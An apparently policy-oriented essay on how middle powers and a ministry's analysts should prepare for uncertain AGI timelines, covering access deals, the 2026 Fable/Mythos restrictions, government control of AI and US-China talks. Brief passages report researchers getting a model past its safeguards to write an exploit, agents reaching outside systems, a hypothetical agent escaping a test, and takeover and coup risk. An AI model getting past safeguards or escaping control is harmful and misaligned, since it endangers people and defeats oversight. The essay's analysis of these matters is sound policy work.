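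He also expects the price to rise by at least $100 billion for each six months of delay. That is $200 billion a year, more than the project's own spending of $125 billion a year. Two and a half years of negotiation would double the price. Even if the governments agreed within a year, the model would appear around the end of 2029, just when AGI arrives on a three-year timeline. On a ten-year timeline, they would have to keep up with the frontier for most of a decade, and Negele and colleagues report that training costs have grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. The project therefore makes most sense if AGI arrives roughly four to seven years from now and Washington is unreliable throughout. Leicht himself prefers to try access deals first and doubts that any of this will happen.

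#### Cheaper plans

*How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), a paper from the British institute Chatham House, uses the term *sovereign AI* for strategies that let a country influence, develop and use AI in line with its own interests. It describes four such strategies. A country can specialise, as the Netherlands does through ASML. It can align with one superpower, as the United Arab Emirates did when it invested in American data centres and gained privileged access to American technology. It can share costs with its neighbours, as EU members do with supercomputers. It can also hedge by buying from several suppliers and building its own systems only where dependence would be dangerous.

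Alignment is probably the quickest option, since the models already exist. But the June order covered every foreigner, including citizens of aligned countries. Hedging would not have helped much if all the suppliers were American. A hedge against Washington has to include at least one model the country can run on its own machines, even if it is worse.

Negele and colleagues want the President of the European Commission to order an *AGI Preparedness Report*, led by a senior political figure and finished within about six months. They reason that hundreds of billions of euros in data centres could go to waste if the technology changed direction, and that Europe might not get a second attempt. Their model is Mario Draghi's 2024 report on competitiveness, which is a slightly awkward choice because a year later the EU had fully carried out 43 of the report's 383 recommendations. Six months is a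 sixth of a three-year timeline, so governments shouldn't wait for the new report before doing obviously useful things such as speeding up permits.

| Strategy | Cost to government | Time to first results | If AGI is 3 years away | If AGI is 10 years away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthen a bottleneck industry | Varies by industry | Months to several years | Helps if the industry already exists | Helps |
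| Trade data centres for access | Low if companies pay | 18–24 months, plus any delay in approval | Helps if approval is fast | Helps |
| Allied frontier model | About $500 billion | About 2 years after launch | Probably too late | Requires continued heavy spending |
| Align with a superpower | Depends on the deal | Months | Helps until the superpower changes its mind | Same risk for longer |
| Hedge between suppliers | Moderate | Months | Keeps routine services running | Helps |
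| AGI Preparedness Report | Very low | About 6 months | Helps if governments act on it | Helps |

### Is it enough to use other countries' models?

Many analysts think middle powers should mostly ignore the frontier and concentrate on adoption. WiredGov's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* argues that a near-frontier model is good enough for most uses in manufacturing, health care and shipping if organisations integrate it properly. Brookings likewise advises middle powers not to try to match the whole American or Chinese AI industry, but to keep enough capacity of their own to have a choice. Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, recommends partnerships between countries with complementary strengths.

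In 2024, 24% of Danish firms used AI, compared with 4% of Romanian firms, according to Eurostat figures cited by Negele and colleagues. Firms in both countries could buy the same American models, so access to the frontier can't explain the sixfold difference. Some of it presumably comes from Denmark's richer and more digital economy, which a government can't copy in a year. But firm size also matters a great deal. Across the EU, 41% of large firms used AI, compared with 11% of small ones. Advice and shared software for small firms, cheaper electricity and a better-trained civil service would help whether AGI arrived in 2030 or 2060.

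Open-weight models make the case stronger. They have been only about four months behind the frontier, and no government can switch off a copy that a hospital already has, though the hospital still needs computers to run it. Leicht accepts that middle powers should have enough domestic computing power for essential services, a much more modest goal than competing to train frontier models.

He doubts that the gap will stay so small. Followers have kept up partly by studying what the leading models can do and training on their answers. If developers keep their best systems private, followers will have less to copy, while the leaders keep using those systems to build better ones. Anthropic already limits the use of Fable for frontier model research. But a company can't easily hide a model that it sells to hundreds of millions of people, and it would lose the revenue if it did. The gap is more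 likely to widen for a few dangerous capabilities than for common ones such as writing letters or software.

#### What can a middle power's own developer achieve?

Mistral, a French company, is the leading developer in the EU. Negele and colleagues report that its best model of 2025, Magistral Medium, scored 75.3% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 85.1% for China's DeepSeek V3.1 and 88% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. Magistral Medium also cost more to use than DeepSeek's model. Mistral had revenue of about $30 million in 2024 and expected $60 million in 2025, while OpenAI was earning at a rate of $10 billion a year by June 2025.

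Getting within a year of the frontier on so little money was impressive, but whether that is close enough depends on the task. METR's time horizons have recently doubled about every four months, so a developer six to 12 months behind has models with horizons between about a third and an eighth as long. If the best models can do a 40-hour task, that developer's models can do one of roughly five to 14 hours. That is plenty for writing hospital discharge letters, but a power company trying to find the flaws in its software before an attacker does might need the better model.

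Leicht thinks governments should not build a national project around a company like Mistral, because a country can buy better models if foreign ones remain available, and a second-best model won't protect it if the United States severely restricts access. But Leicht overlooks disruptions like the one in June. An older domestic model could keep public services running when access disappears for a few weeks or a supplier suddenly raises its prices. Mistral is worth supporting as insurance, provided that ministers don't mistake it for a way to reach the frontier.

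### Why is access now a matter for foreign ministries?

The 2026 restrictions applied to the most capable models, and especially to their cyber abilities. Claude Opus 4.8 stayed online throughout the Fable dispute, so most businesses could keep working with a slightly older system. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that at the end of June Washington had also asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners. A country outside such a group loses little economic growth in a few weeks, but its hospitals and electricity companies may have to defend themselves without tools that American companies already have.

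This is the best argument for moving some of the ministry's ten analysts to the frontier developers, even if AGI is far away. The settlement that restored Fable was between Anthropic and the US government. Cyber Security News (2026) reports that the company agreed to look for and disclose security risks and to work with officials on releasing current and future models. The Commerce Department reserved the right to reimpose licences. Other governments need to know how that arrangement works, because it will affect what their citizens can use.

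An ally can ask for several things that Washington could easily grant, such as notice before a model becomes unavailable, or an exemption for approved hospitals and network operators. Leicht expects access to the most sensitive systems to depend less on hosting data centres than on meeting American security standards, including limits on ties with China. Tom Reed, who interviewed him on 80,000 Hours, cited a report in *Wired* that the Fable order arose partly because Anthropic had given Mythos access to SK Telecom, a South Korean company that the administration alleged had links to China. Leicht says officials were worried about cybersecurity at home and hardly considered their allies. If the *Wired* report is right, the ministry should find out which of its country's companies might prompt the same objection and deal with the problem before applying for access.

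Washington may still be too unpredictable for any of this to work. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser quoted by Kahn, could not understand a policy of selling advanced chips to China while banning Britain from the best American models. But two or three people at the ministry can pursue an agreement, and they would also learn which services most need a fallback.

### What have governments chosen?

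The **European Union** has put most of its effort into computing power and AI adoption. As of November 2025, it planned up to five "AI Gigafactories" for 2027 or 2028, with about 500,000 advanced chips between them. That is one-sixth of Leicht's estimate for a frontier project, and the chips would be spread over several sites. The wider InvestAI programme aims to raise €200 billion, but only about €7 billion was new public money. The EU has also set aside about €1 billion to speed up adoption in 11 sectors, with some 250 local centres to help smaller firms.

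France and Germany announced a Frontier AI Initiative that November, explicitly aimed at building leading models, but gave few details. By the following June, Leicht had complained that the Commission had watered down both the initiative and the Gigafactories until neither was ambitious. His criticism is fair if their purpose is to catch up with OpenAI. But the Gigafactories' chips could still run open-weight models for European hospitals and universities, which would be a sensible reason to buy them.

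**Britain** has spent more on understanding the frontier. Its AI Security Institute began with £100 million, more than twice the starting budget of the EU's AI Office, and it can test leading American models before most governments know much about them. Negele and colleagues report an informed estimate that at least 300 people across the institute and its parent department work on AI policy and on tracking AI's progress. A separate Sovereign AI Unit has up to £500 million to build national capabilities. These sums are far below the cost of a frontier model, but the institute's work is useful if timelines are short because it is already under way. Britain has had less success attracting American data centres, as OpenAI's retreat showed.

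Japan is hedging. *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* describes how it relies on Nvidia and American cloud companies for computing power and the best models, while working with the Japanese company SoftBank on infrastructure and paying for Japanese-language models for government services. If Washington restricted a frontier model again, Japanese offices could keep handling routine paperwork on a domestic one. But Japan's cyber defenders would have the same difficulty as everyone else's, because a model built to write good Japanese is unlikely to be the best at finding software flaws.

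## How much do governments control what AI does?

When Anthropic's Fable 5 returned after 19 days offline in June 2026, the underlying model was the same, but the US government had changed its mind about who could use it. Many scholars think most of AI's effects over the next few years will depend on decisions of this kind. They argue that political control matters more than what models can do, because laws and political power determine who may deploy a system, on whom, who bears the consequences of its mistakes and who gets the benefits. If they are right, an analyst can learn more about AI's near future by studying parliaments, courts and procurement offices than by studying benchmarks.

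Suppose two countries buy the same AI system to detect benefit fraud, and it wrongly accuses 2% of honest claimants. In the first country, the agency stops payments automatically, so 2,000 of every 100,000 honest claimants lose their income until they win an appeal. In the second, an official must check each accusation before anyone loses money, and most of the 2,000 never notice anything. A new model with half the errors would still leave 1,000 people without an income in the first country. Copying the second country's rule would protect most of the 2,000 without a better model, although the agency would have to pay for the officials.

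The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson make a historical version of this argument in *Power and Progress* (2023). In the first decades of Britain's industrial revolution, output per worker rose but wages hardly did, and Acemoglu and Johnson think workers got a better share only after they gained political and bargaining power. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik, Shalizi and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to markets and bureaucracies, which also organise information that many people have produced. On this view, a model's effect on society depends on who controls it.

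People who expect AGI soon can agree that all of this is true of present systems. They worry about systems that nobody has built yet, and a rule about benefit fraud doesn't affect whether a company trains one.

### When have governments changed how people use AI?

China's rules on human-like AI services, such as companion chatbots, took effect on 15 July 2026. The South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable customised human-like agents as the date approached. The companies stopped offering these agents, though their models could still play the same roles. Conditions favoured the government, because a few large companies serve most users and depend on its goodwill. The government can do much less about someone who runs an open-weight model as a companion on a home computer.

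In August 2026, Texas paused grid approvals for data centres. Training and running AI models both require electricity, so officials can delay both even if they have no opinion about AGI. A developer can still build in another state or generate its own power, but this takes time and money. The effect on AI as a whole depends on how many other places also pause approvals.

The **US order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5** went further, and Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) calls it unprecedented. American export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner as an export even if that person is in the United States, so an order about foreigners could stop an American company from serving customers at home. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to consider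 whether they now need ways to check their users' nationality.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable to identify software flaws despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code that exploited a flaw. Anthropic then tested other models and found that several weaker ones could identify the same flaws. Every model it tried, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could write the same exploit. If this is right, the order deprived customers of a product while attackers could still get the same help from other models. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion. But CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) reports that the government gave the company no specific details of its concern. By Anthropic's account, the government had also tested Fable before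 its launch.

In response to the order, Anthropic trained a new *classifier*, a smaller AI system that blocks dangerous requests. Anthropic says it stops the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The government could withdraw a frontier model within hours and get the company to change it within weeks, but it is much less clear that officials knew which model or ability they needed to restrict.

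The **European Union** has strong formal powers that have yet to make much visible difference. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents from a company, test its models, require it to withdraw them from the EU market, and fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion.

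Four months of quiet are weak evidence that these powers don't matter. Investigations usually take longer than that, and companies often change their behaviour to avoid one. Most of the leading developers signed the EU's voluntary code of practice in 2025, a year before the Commission could fine them, though Meta refused. A more serious limit is that the rules mainly cover models that companies put on the EU market. A developer that kept its best system in California for its own research might largely escape them.

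### Who decides what an army may do with AI?

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about who sets the limits on a model's use once a government has bought it. Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. After months of negotiations failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk under two different laws. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

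Two courts reached different conclusions. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, struck down one supply chain risk designation of Anthropic as unlawful retaliation for the company's views on AI safety. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (Kelley, 2026) reports that she found no meaningful threat to national security in Anthropic's products. Lin also blocked President Trump's government-wide ban on Anthropic and an order forbidding military contractors to do any business with the company.

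On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority thought the Pentagon had "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work the department considered authorised, according to Associated Press' *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and defence work, but Lin's ruling protects the company's other business with the government and its contractors.

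Claude's abilities were a minor part of the dispute and mattered mainly because Anthropic argued that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons. The government could punish Anthropic but could not make it drop its limits. The two also needed each other. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that in late June the administration cleared more than 100 American companies and federal agencies to use Mythos 5. Anthropic was preparing to go public and had good reason to avoid another fight.

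#### Could AI concentrate power?

Some scholars agree that politics will decide AI's effects but fear that AI will also change politics by giving a few people too much control. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that anyone who wants to seize power normally needs help from soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse. AI systems that did those jobs might obey whoever controlled them.

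Mass surveillance is a good example because it used to require many people. Suppose a government wants to read every message sent by a million citizens, who each send 50 a day. If an analyst can read 1,000 messages a day, the government needs 50,000 analysts, any of whom might refuse, leak the plan or work slowly. With a capable enough model, a few dozen technicians could run the same programme.

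Anthropic's refusal provided some of the restraint that those 50,000 people's consciences might once have provided. This protection is fragile because the government can buy from a competitor. It is also odd, since few people would want a company's terms of service to decide what an elected government's army may do. A law against mass surveillance would bind every supplier and every president until a legislature repealed it. The Pentagon case therefore supports the claim that law and power determine AI's effects, but it does not show that voters will be in control.

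The AI Now Institute is more worried about power passing to companies. It argues that treating AI as a national contest helps American developers win support from governments and makes them seem too strategically important to be allowed to fail. The two fears are compatible, because if a government and three suppliers depend on each other, the government may be unable to discipline the suppliers and they may be unable to refuse its demands.

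### Who can slow the frontier?

Governments have had much less influence over the training of new models. In 2026 the companies themselves announced the main pauses in training and release, after their AI agents had reached outside systems.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that the industry coordinate the pace of progress, and that countries cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first step unilaterally, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. A few days later, Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns.

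Coordination is the hard part of slowing down, because a company that slows down alone falls behind. If time horizons double every four months, a company that paused for two months while a rival carried on would end up with a time horizon about 30% shorter than the rival's. It might accept that once, after a frightening incident, but is unlikely to do so routinely. If all the leading companies slowed down together, none would fall behind, but an agreement between competitors to hold back their products might break antitrust law unless the government allowed it.

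The US government has so far preferred voluntary commitments. On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's preferred name for AI. The accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but nobody can enforce it in court. It might still change companies' behaviour if auditors publish their findings and customers or investors care about them. But the public would learn little if audits worked like METR's report on Anthropic, from which the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

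After the Fable dispute, Anthropic offered the government earlier access to new models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with staff to help test them. It also called for strong regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers. But the offer is for access before release, and by then the company has already trained the model and may have been using it for months.

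| Case in 2026 | Who decided | What changed | Direct effect on training new models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable and Mythos order, June | US Commerce Department | Who could use two models | None on American staff; foreign staff lost access to the two models |
| Human-like AI rules, July | Chinese regulators | Features offered to consumers | None |
| Data-centre pause, August | Texas authorities | Grid approvals | Possible delay to computing power |
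| AI Act powers, August | European Commission | Little visible so far | Small if the model stays off the EU market |
| Anthropic designation, upheld in September | Pentagon and courts | Military use of Claude | None |
| Pauses after incidents | Companies | Training and release | Large while they lasted |
| White House accord, September | President and companies | Promises of controls and audits | Depends on the companies |

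The table partly supports both camps. When AI's use changed suddenly, a government was usually responsible and the models' abilities had little to do with it, which favours those who want analysts to study law and institutions. But only companies made decisions that directly stopped training, which favours those who want more analysts watching the companies. The simplest reading is that governments have strong control over everyday uses of AI but weak control over frontier development.

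None of the governments in the table tried to stop a training run, however, so their control over training is untested. In principle, training should be easier to control than everyday use, because only a few companies train frontier models, in large buildings that need specialised chips and enormous amounts of electricity, while millions of firms and individuals use AI. The June order also showed how quickly the US government can act against a new model.

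The main thing governments lack is timely information about models that companies use only internally. If AI research speeds up as *AI 2027* expects, a company could use the world's most important AI system internally for months before any regulator had a reason to ask about it. A government that learned of the system only at release would still have all its legal powers but very little time to use them.

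### What have Washington and Beijing agreed?

At their September summit in Washington, Trump and Xi made the channel for talks they had discussed in May more formal. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. They also agreed on a direct channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) includes both official texts, which are almost identical except that the American one uses "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese one uses "AI". The White House had said that the two leaders agreed to use the American term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

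An incident channel between the United States and China could keep either government from mistaking an AI accident for an attack. Suppose an AI agent escapes from an American company's test and disables a Chinese port. A quick, credible explanation from Washington might prevent retaliation, but American officials can give one only if the company notices what its agent has done and tells them promptly.

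On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to share good practice in testing advanced models before release. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he also warned against illusions about their differences. Those differences were visible on 16 November, when the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on advanced chips, including those in data centres outside China where Chinese companies can rent computing power. Three days later, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes hand-holding and a brief hug but reports no settlement of the dispute over chips.

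Bessent announced one new agreement afterwards, that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports an interview in which he described the agreement as covering "any military decisions" and also as covering only major military actions. The second version covers far less, because most decisions in a war are small. "Involved" is also vague. An officer who approves 200 targets an hour has 18 seconds for each but still counts as involved. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the Chinese state news agency's account, according to which Xi said more generally that the two countries should keep AI under human control.

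The pledge extends a narrower one from November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. It is useful as a standard each side can hold the other to. The public accounts don't describe how either side could check compliance, or mention any limits on what companies may train.

Trump has also ruled out going much further. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen he opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi urged coordination on safety. Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ* reports that he conceded the technology had some bad elements that people had to manage carefully, but said the United States would not allow any form of globalist regulation. Amodei's third step, global cooperation, therefore has a forum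 but does not yet have the American president's support. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in December.

This mixture of talks and rivalry may last. In *High vs. Low AGI*, Max (2025) predicts that governance will split, with countries continuing to cooperate on commercial systems and technical standards but remaining secretive and distrustful about strategic systems. He bases this on the EU and Russia, which kept trading energy while their security relations collapsed. He notes that the trade did not change Moscow's strategic calculations. Similarly, both countries could benefit from sharing methods for testing chatbots without slowing a race.

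### Does talk of AGI and a race serve the companies?

Critics argue that the race is partly a sales pitch. Transformer presents the most detailed evidence. It reports that Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an AGI project comparable to the Manhattan Project, and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars of government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was "just being used as a sales pitch". Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018 that privacy rules on technologies such as facial recognition could put American companies behind Chinese ones. In 2024, a campaign funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that SB 1047, a Californian bill requiring safety tests for powerful models, would let China take the lead. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its proposals for Trump's AI Action Plan and used it to justify every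 request, including looser copyright rules.

The AI Now Institute found the same argument in earlier campaigns against a federal data protection law, a package of antitrust reforms and a bill on AI accountability. It thinks companies once used the argument mainly to avoid rules, but now also use it to seek subsidies, public investment and help with data centres.

It is harder to show how much this lobbying achieved. Palantir won defence contracts worth up to $10 billion and Scale AI won one worth $249 million while their chief executives were warning about China, but the Pentagon would probably have bought a lot of AI anyway. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, but his stated objection was that it singled out the largest models regardless of their use, and a year later he signed a lighter law on frontier AI. There is strong evidence that companies cite the AI race when they lobby, but the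 evidence that this wins arguments they would otherwise lose is mostly circumstantial.

*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) uses the term *deep hype* for promises of civilisational change set so far into an undefined future that nobody can check them now. It argues that such promises keep attracting money and attention, and make democratic oversight look obsolete. The term fits some talk about AGI well, especially when the speaker gives neither a date nor a definition. It fits short timelines less well, because a forecast that AI will do most cognitive work by 2029 can be shown to be wrong. The estimates in *AI 2027* have already moved, and its forecasters have had to explain why. The criticism becomes stronger each time a forecaster postpones the date without saying what would prove the forecast wrong.

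A claim that AGI is near can serve an AI company's interests and still be true. But if the company would make that claim whatever its researchers had found, the claim should not move anyone's estimate in either direction. Measurements such as METR's are the nearest thing to an independent check, though even those depend partly on what the companies let outsiders see.

Denying that AGI is near can be just as profitable. Transformer reports that White House adviser Sriram Krishnan, a former partner at Andreessen Horowitz, called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction and said events had more or less disproved it. A distant AGI gives governments less reason to regulate frontier models or restrict chip exports, which suits investors in AI companies, and Nvidia even more. Anthropic, which expects powerful AI soon, wants tighter export controls. Companies' interests explain fairly well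 which policies they support, but because those interests conflict, they can't be used to predict when AGI will arrive. The critics have commitments too, and Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, which, as Open Philanthropy, also funded two of the research organisations that the article says shaped Biden's China policy.

The claim that AGI is near should also be assessed separately from the claim that China is racing towards it, because the evidence for the second is much weaker. Transformer notes that even China's five-year plan of March 2026 says only that the country will explore ways of developing general AI. A person could think AGI is likely by 2030 and still believe that the story of a Chinese Manhattan Project in 2017 was made up.

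Repeating the race story could still help make it true. Max describes how politicians can turn a commercial technology into a security matter by convincing their audience that it threatens survival, which makes emergency measures look reasonable. The audience can include the other side. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. One Chinese participant pointed to the plan's opening line, which says that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. The participant said it made life very difficult for people in China who were arguing for safety rules.

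## How should analysts divide their attention when the date of AGI is uncertain?

The head of planning still has to assign her ten analysts, and nobody can tell her when AGI will arrive. Serious forecasts run from the next few years to the middle of the century and beyond. She might simply go by probability, so that a 30% chance of AGI within five years earns three analysts. But that leaves out how much good the analysts could do in each case. Multiplying probability by leverage takes account of both:

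weight of a timeline = probability × leverage

Suppose the head of a research team puts the chance of AGI within five years at 30%, and thinks her staff could do three times as much good if it comes that soon as if it comes later. The near timeline gets a weight of 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 and the far one 0.7 × 1 = 0.7, so the near one deserves more attention even though it is less likely. If her staff could do only a third as much good on the near timeline as on the far one, its weight would fall to 0.1, and she could reasonably assign one person to it.

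### Do the right actions depend on the date?

Campos thought in 2022 that they did. He listed what he expected to be true if AGI arrived before or after 2030, with his confidence in each judgement:

| | AGI before 2030 | AGI after 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is building it | A company that was already trying in 2022 (85%) | More companies (90%) and some governments (80%) |
| Suppliers of computing power | Still few (60%) | More than in 2022 (90%) |
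| Politics | National policy has no strong positive effect (70%) | China is more likely to lead than before 2030 (85%) |
| Where to work | With the companies (75%) | With national governments (65%) and AI safety researchers in China (80%) |

Each percentage in the last row is the chance that a kind of work is more valuable on that timeline than on the other, so 65% for national governments is only a mild preference.

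Campos defined a strong effect as something like forcing companies to cut their best models off from outside networks during training. No government has done that, so his 70% estimate still looks reasonable. His explanation was that governments are slow, but the US order against Fable and Mythos complicates that. The Commerce Department acted within days of the models' launch because it could use existing export powers. Governments may be slow mainly when they have to create new powers, which is a reason to create the right ones early.

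Brundage (2022), in *Why AGI timeline research/discourse might be overrated*, accepted that forecasts of AGI matter but thought improving them would help less than people expected, because the right actions mostly don't depend on the date. He has since changed his mind about forecasting because most policymakers have to be persuaded that a situation is urgent before they will act, and someone has to explain credibly why it is.

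Campos and Brundage disagree less than they seem to. Campos wrote that people could do almost everything on his list at once if there were no trade-offs, but that talent is limited. Brundage may be right that a large government should do the same dozen things regardless of when AGI arrives. But a ministry with ten analysts can do perhaps four of them, and the expected date helps it choose which.

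### How likely must near AGI be to justify a switch?

Some invented numbers illustrate what the choice depends on. Here *frontier work* means tracking the leading companies, negotiating access to their models and preparing for what they might release. *Other work* means studying energy, labour markets, regulation and adoption.

| Value of one analyst's work | AGI is near | AGI is far |
|---|---|---|
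| Frontier work | 10 | 2 |
| Other work | 1 | 4 |

If *p* is the probability that AGI is near, frontier work has the higher expected value when

10p + 2(1 − p) > 1p + 4(1 − p)

This simplifies to 11p > 2, so frontier work is the better choice once *p* exceeds 2/11, or about 18%. With these values, the ministry should favour frontier work even if it thinks AGI is probably far off.

The threshold depends only on two differences. Frontier work is worth 9 more than other work if AGI is near, and other work is worth 2 more if AGI is far. The threshold is the second difference divided by the sum of both, 2/(9 + 2). Changing the values can move it a long way:

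| Change to the original values | Threshold |
|---|---|
| None | 18% |
| Frontier work is worth 20 if AGI is near | 10% |
| Frontier work is worth nothing if AGI is far | 31% |
| Other work is worth 10 if AGI is far | 47% |
| Frontier work is worth only 3 if AGI is near | 50% |
| The last two changes together | 80% |

Officials in the US Commerce Department, who can take a model off the market, might reasonably use 20. A ministry in a country without a frontier developer should probably start closer to 3, unless it has a realistic chance of negotiating access. Two governments with the same forecast could therefore be right to set opposite priorities. The ministry would also learn more by working out what its analysts could achieve than by arguing over whether the chance of near AGI is 25% or 30%.

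#### Why not move everyone?

By this arithmetic, all ten analysts should do other work at 17% and frontier work at 19%. That would make sense only if the tenth analyst achieved as much as the first. In practice, the first analyst assigned to the companies finds out whom to call at each one and what the companies have agreed with the US government. A tenth would add little, because the other nine would already be reading the same announcements.

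A simple way to include this is to assume that a team's output grows with the square root of its size, so that four analysts achieve twice as much as one. The best number to put on frontier work, out of ten, is then:

| Probability that AGI is near | If frontier work is worth 10 on the near timeline | If it is worth 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3 | 2 |
| 10% | 4 | 2 |
| 30% | 7 | 4 |
| 50% | 8 | 5 |

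A mixed team is best in every row, and it also protects the ministry against errors in its own estimates. At 30% in the middle column, the best split is seven analysts on frontier work and three on other work, but an even split would achieve almost 99% as much. Putting all ten on frontier work would achieve 82% as much as the best split, and putting none on it would achieve only 58%.

The square-root rule overestimates how well very small teams can divide their attention. One analyst who has to follow five companies, negotiate access and run crisis exercises may do none of these well. A ministry with three analysts instead of ten might do better to specialise and share its findings with neighbours that specialise in something else.

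### On which timelines could people do the most good?

Forethought tried to estimate leverage in January 2026, in what it calls a rough research note. It wrote for people who want to prevent AI systems from taking control from humanity and to improve the long-term future, which is a wider aim than most foreign ministries have. It compares three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research:

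| Date | Likely leader | The world at that point |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | One of today's leading American companies | Little AI use in government or outside software, and no binding international agreements |
| End of 2035 | Probably the United States, possibly China | A decade's experience with AI, and perhaps different leading companies |
| End of 2045 | The United States or China, about equally likely | AI deeply integrated into the economy, and probably slower progress after automation |

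People usually ask on which timeline they could most reduce the risk of a takeover. Forethought adds that preventing a takeover is worth more if the future that follows is better. It estimates that a future without a takeover would be 30–50% more valuable on the 2035 timeline than on the 2027 one. Cutting the risk by one percentage point on the 2035 timeline would therefore do as much good as cutting it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points on the 2027 timeline.

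The estimate comes from two authors' guesses about four hurdles. If the world avoids a takeover, it must still prevent fewer than 20 people from controlling nearly everything, avoid other catastrophes such as a great-power war, put people with good enough values in charge, and have them reflect and cooperate well. Each author multiplied the four probabilities. For 2027, one got 0.21 and the other 0.044, a nearly fivefold difference. The two authors' ratios between timelines are closer to each other, but these are fragile too. One author's four figures for 2045 multiply to about 0.16, although the note gives 0.14. Both authors say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have ranked the short timeline first.

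Their results also depend on the political judgement that extreme concentration of power is much more likely under Chinese leadership. The 2045 future does worst in their estimates mainly because China is more likely to lead by then. A reader who rejected that judgement would probably rank long timelines higher.

Forethought's advice depends less on these numbers. It thinks researchers and policymakers who already know the subject and can start at once should concentrate on shorter timelines, because they can still reduce the risk quickly. Funders should focus on dates closer to 2035, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two, before new organisations can hire and train anyone. People who mainly want to improve a future without a takeover should look beyond ten years. The ministry could apply the same reasoning to its staff and training budget, since analysts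 who already know the companies are most useful if AGI is near and training new ones is worth more if it is further away.

Few people are preparing for AGI to arrive in the next three years, so each of them has more leverage. They can also plan in greater detail, because the leading companies and the American president will probably be the same in 2028 as they are now. And a ministry that prepares for early AGI can turn to slower work if AGI hasn't arrived by 2030, but if it starts with the slower work and AGI comes early, it will be too late to prepare. Work on later AGI has advantages too, since junior analysts will have more influence in ten years and a proposal that Washington rejects today may appeal to a later administration. President Trump's opposition to global AI rules makes a treaty a poor project for 2027, but it is little guide to a treaty's prospects in 2035.

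People who want to work on the cases where their effort could still change the outcome may focus on either early or later AGI, depending on how dangerous they think AI is. Someone who thinks disaster is unlikely may expect most of the danger to come from unusually early AGI, before anyone has prepared, and so work on that. But if they think disaster is very likely, they may regard the early cases as lost and work on the later ones, where success is still possible.

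### What if the ministry plans for the whole range?

Toby Ord, an Oxford researcher, argues in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* that planners should stop choosing between short and long timelines. He compares a minister who picks a convenient date from the credible range to the mayor of a town beside a volcano with a 20% chance of erupting next year. The mayor can't plan as if the volcano won't erupt just because experts agree that it might not. The minister also can't wait for the uncertainty to clear, because it probably won't clear until events have begun.

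Ord wants most governments to hedge more against early AGI by giving it somewhat more attention than its probability alone would justify. But he worries that many people who already work on AI risk full time may have gone beyond hedging and started betting on an early date.

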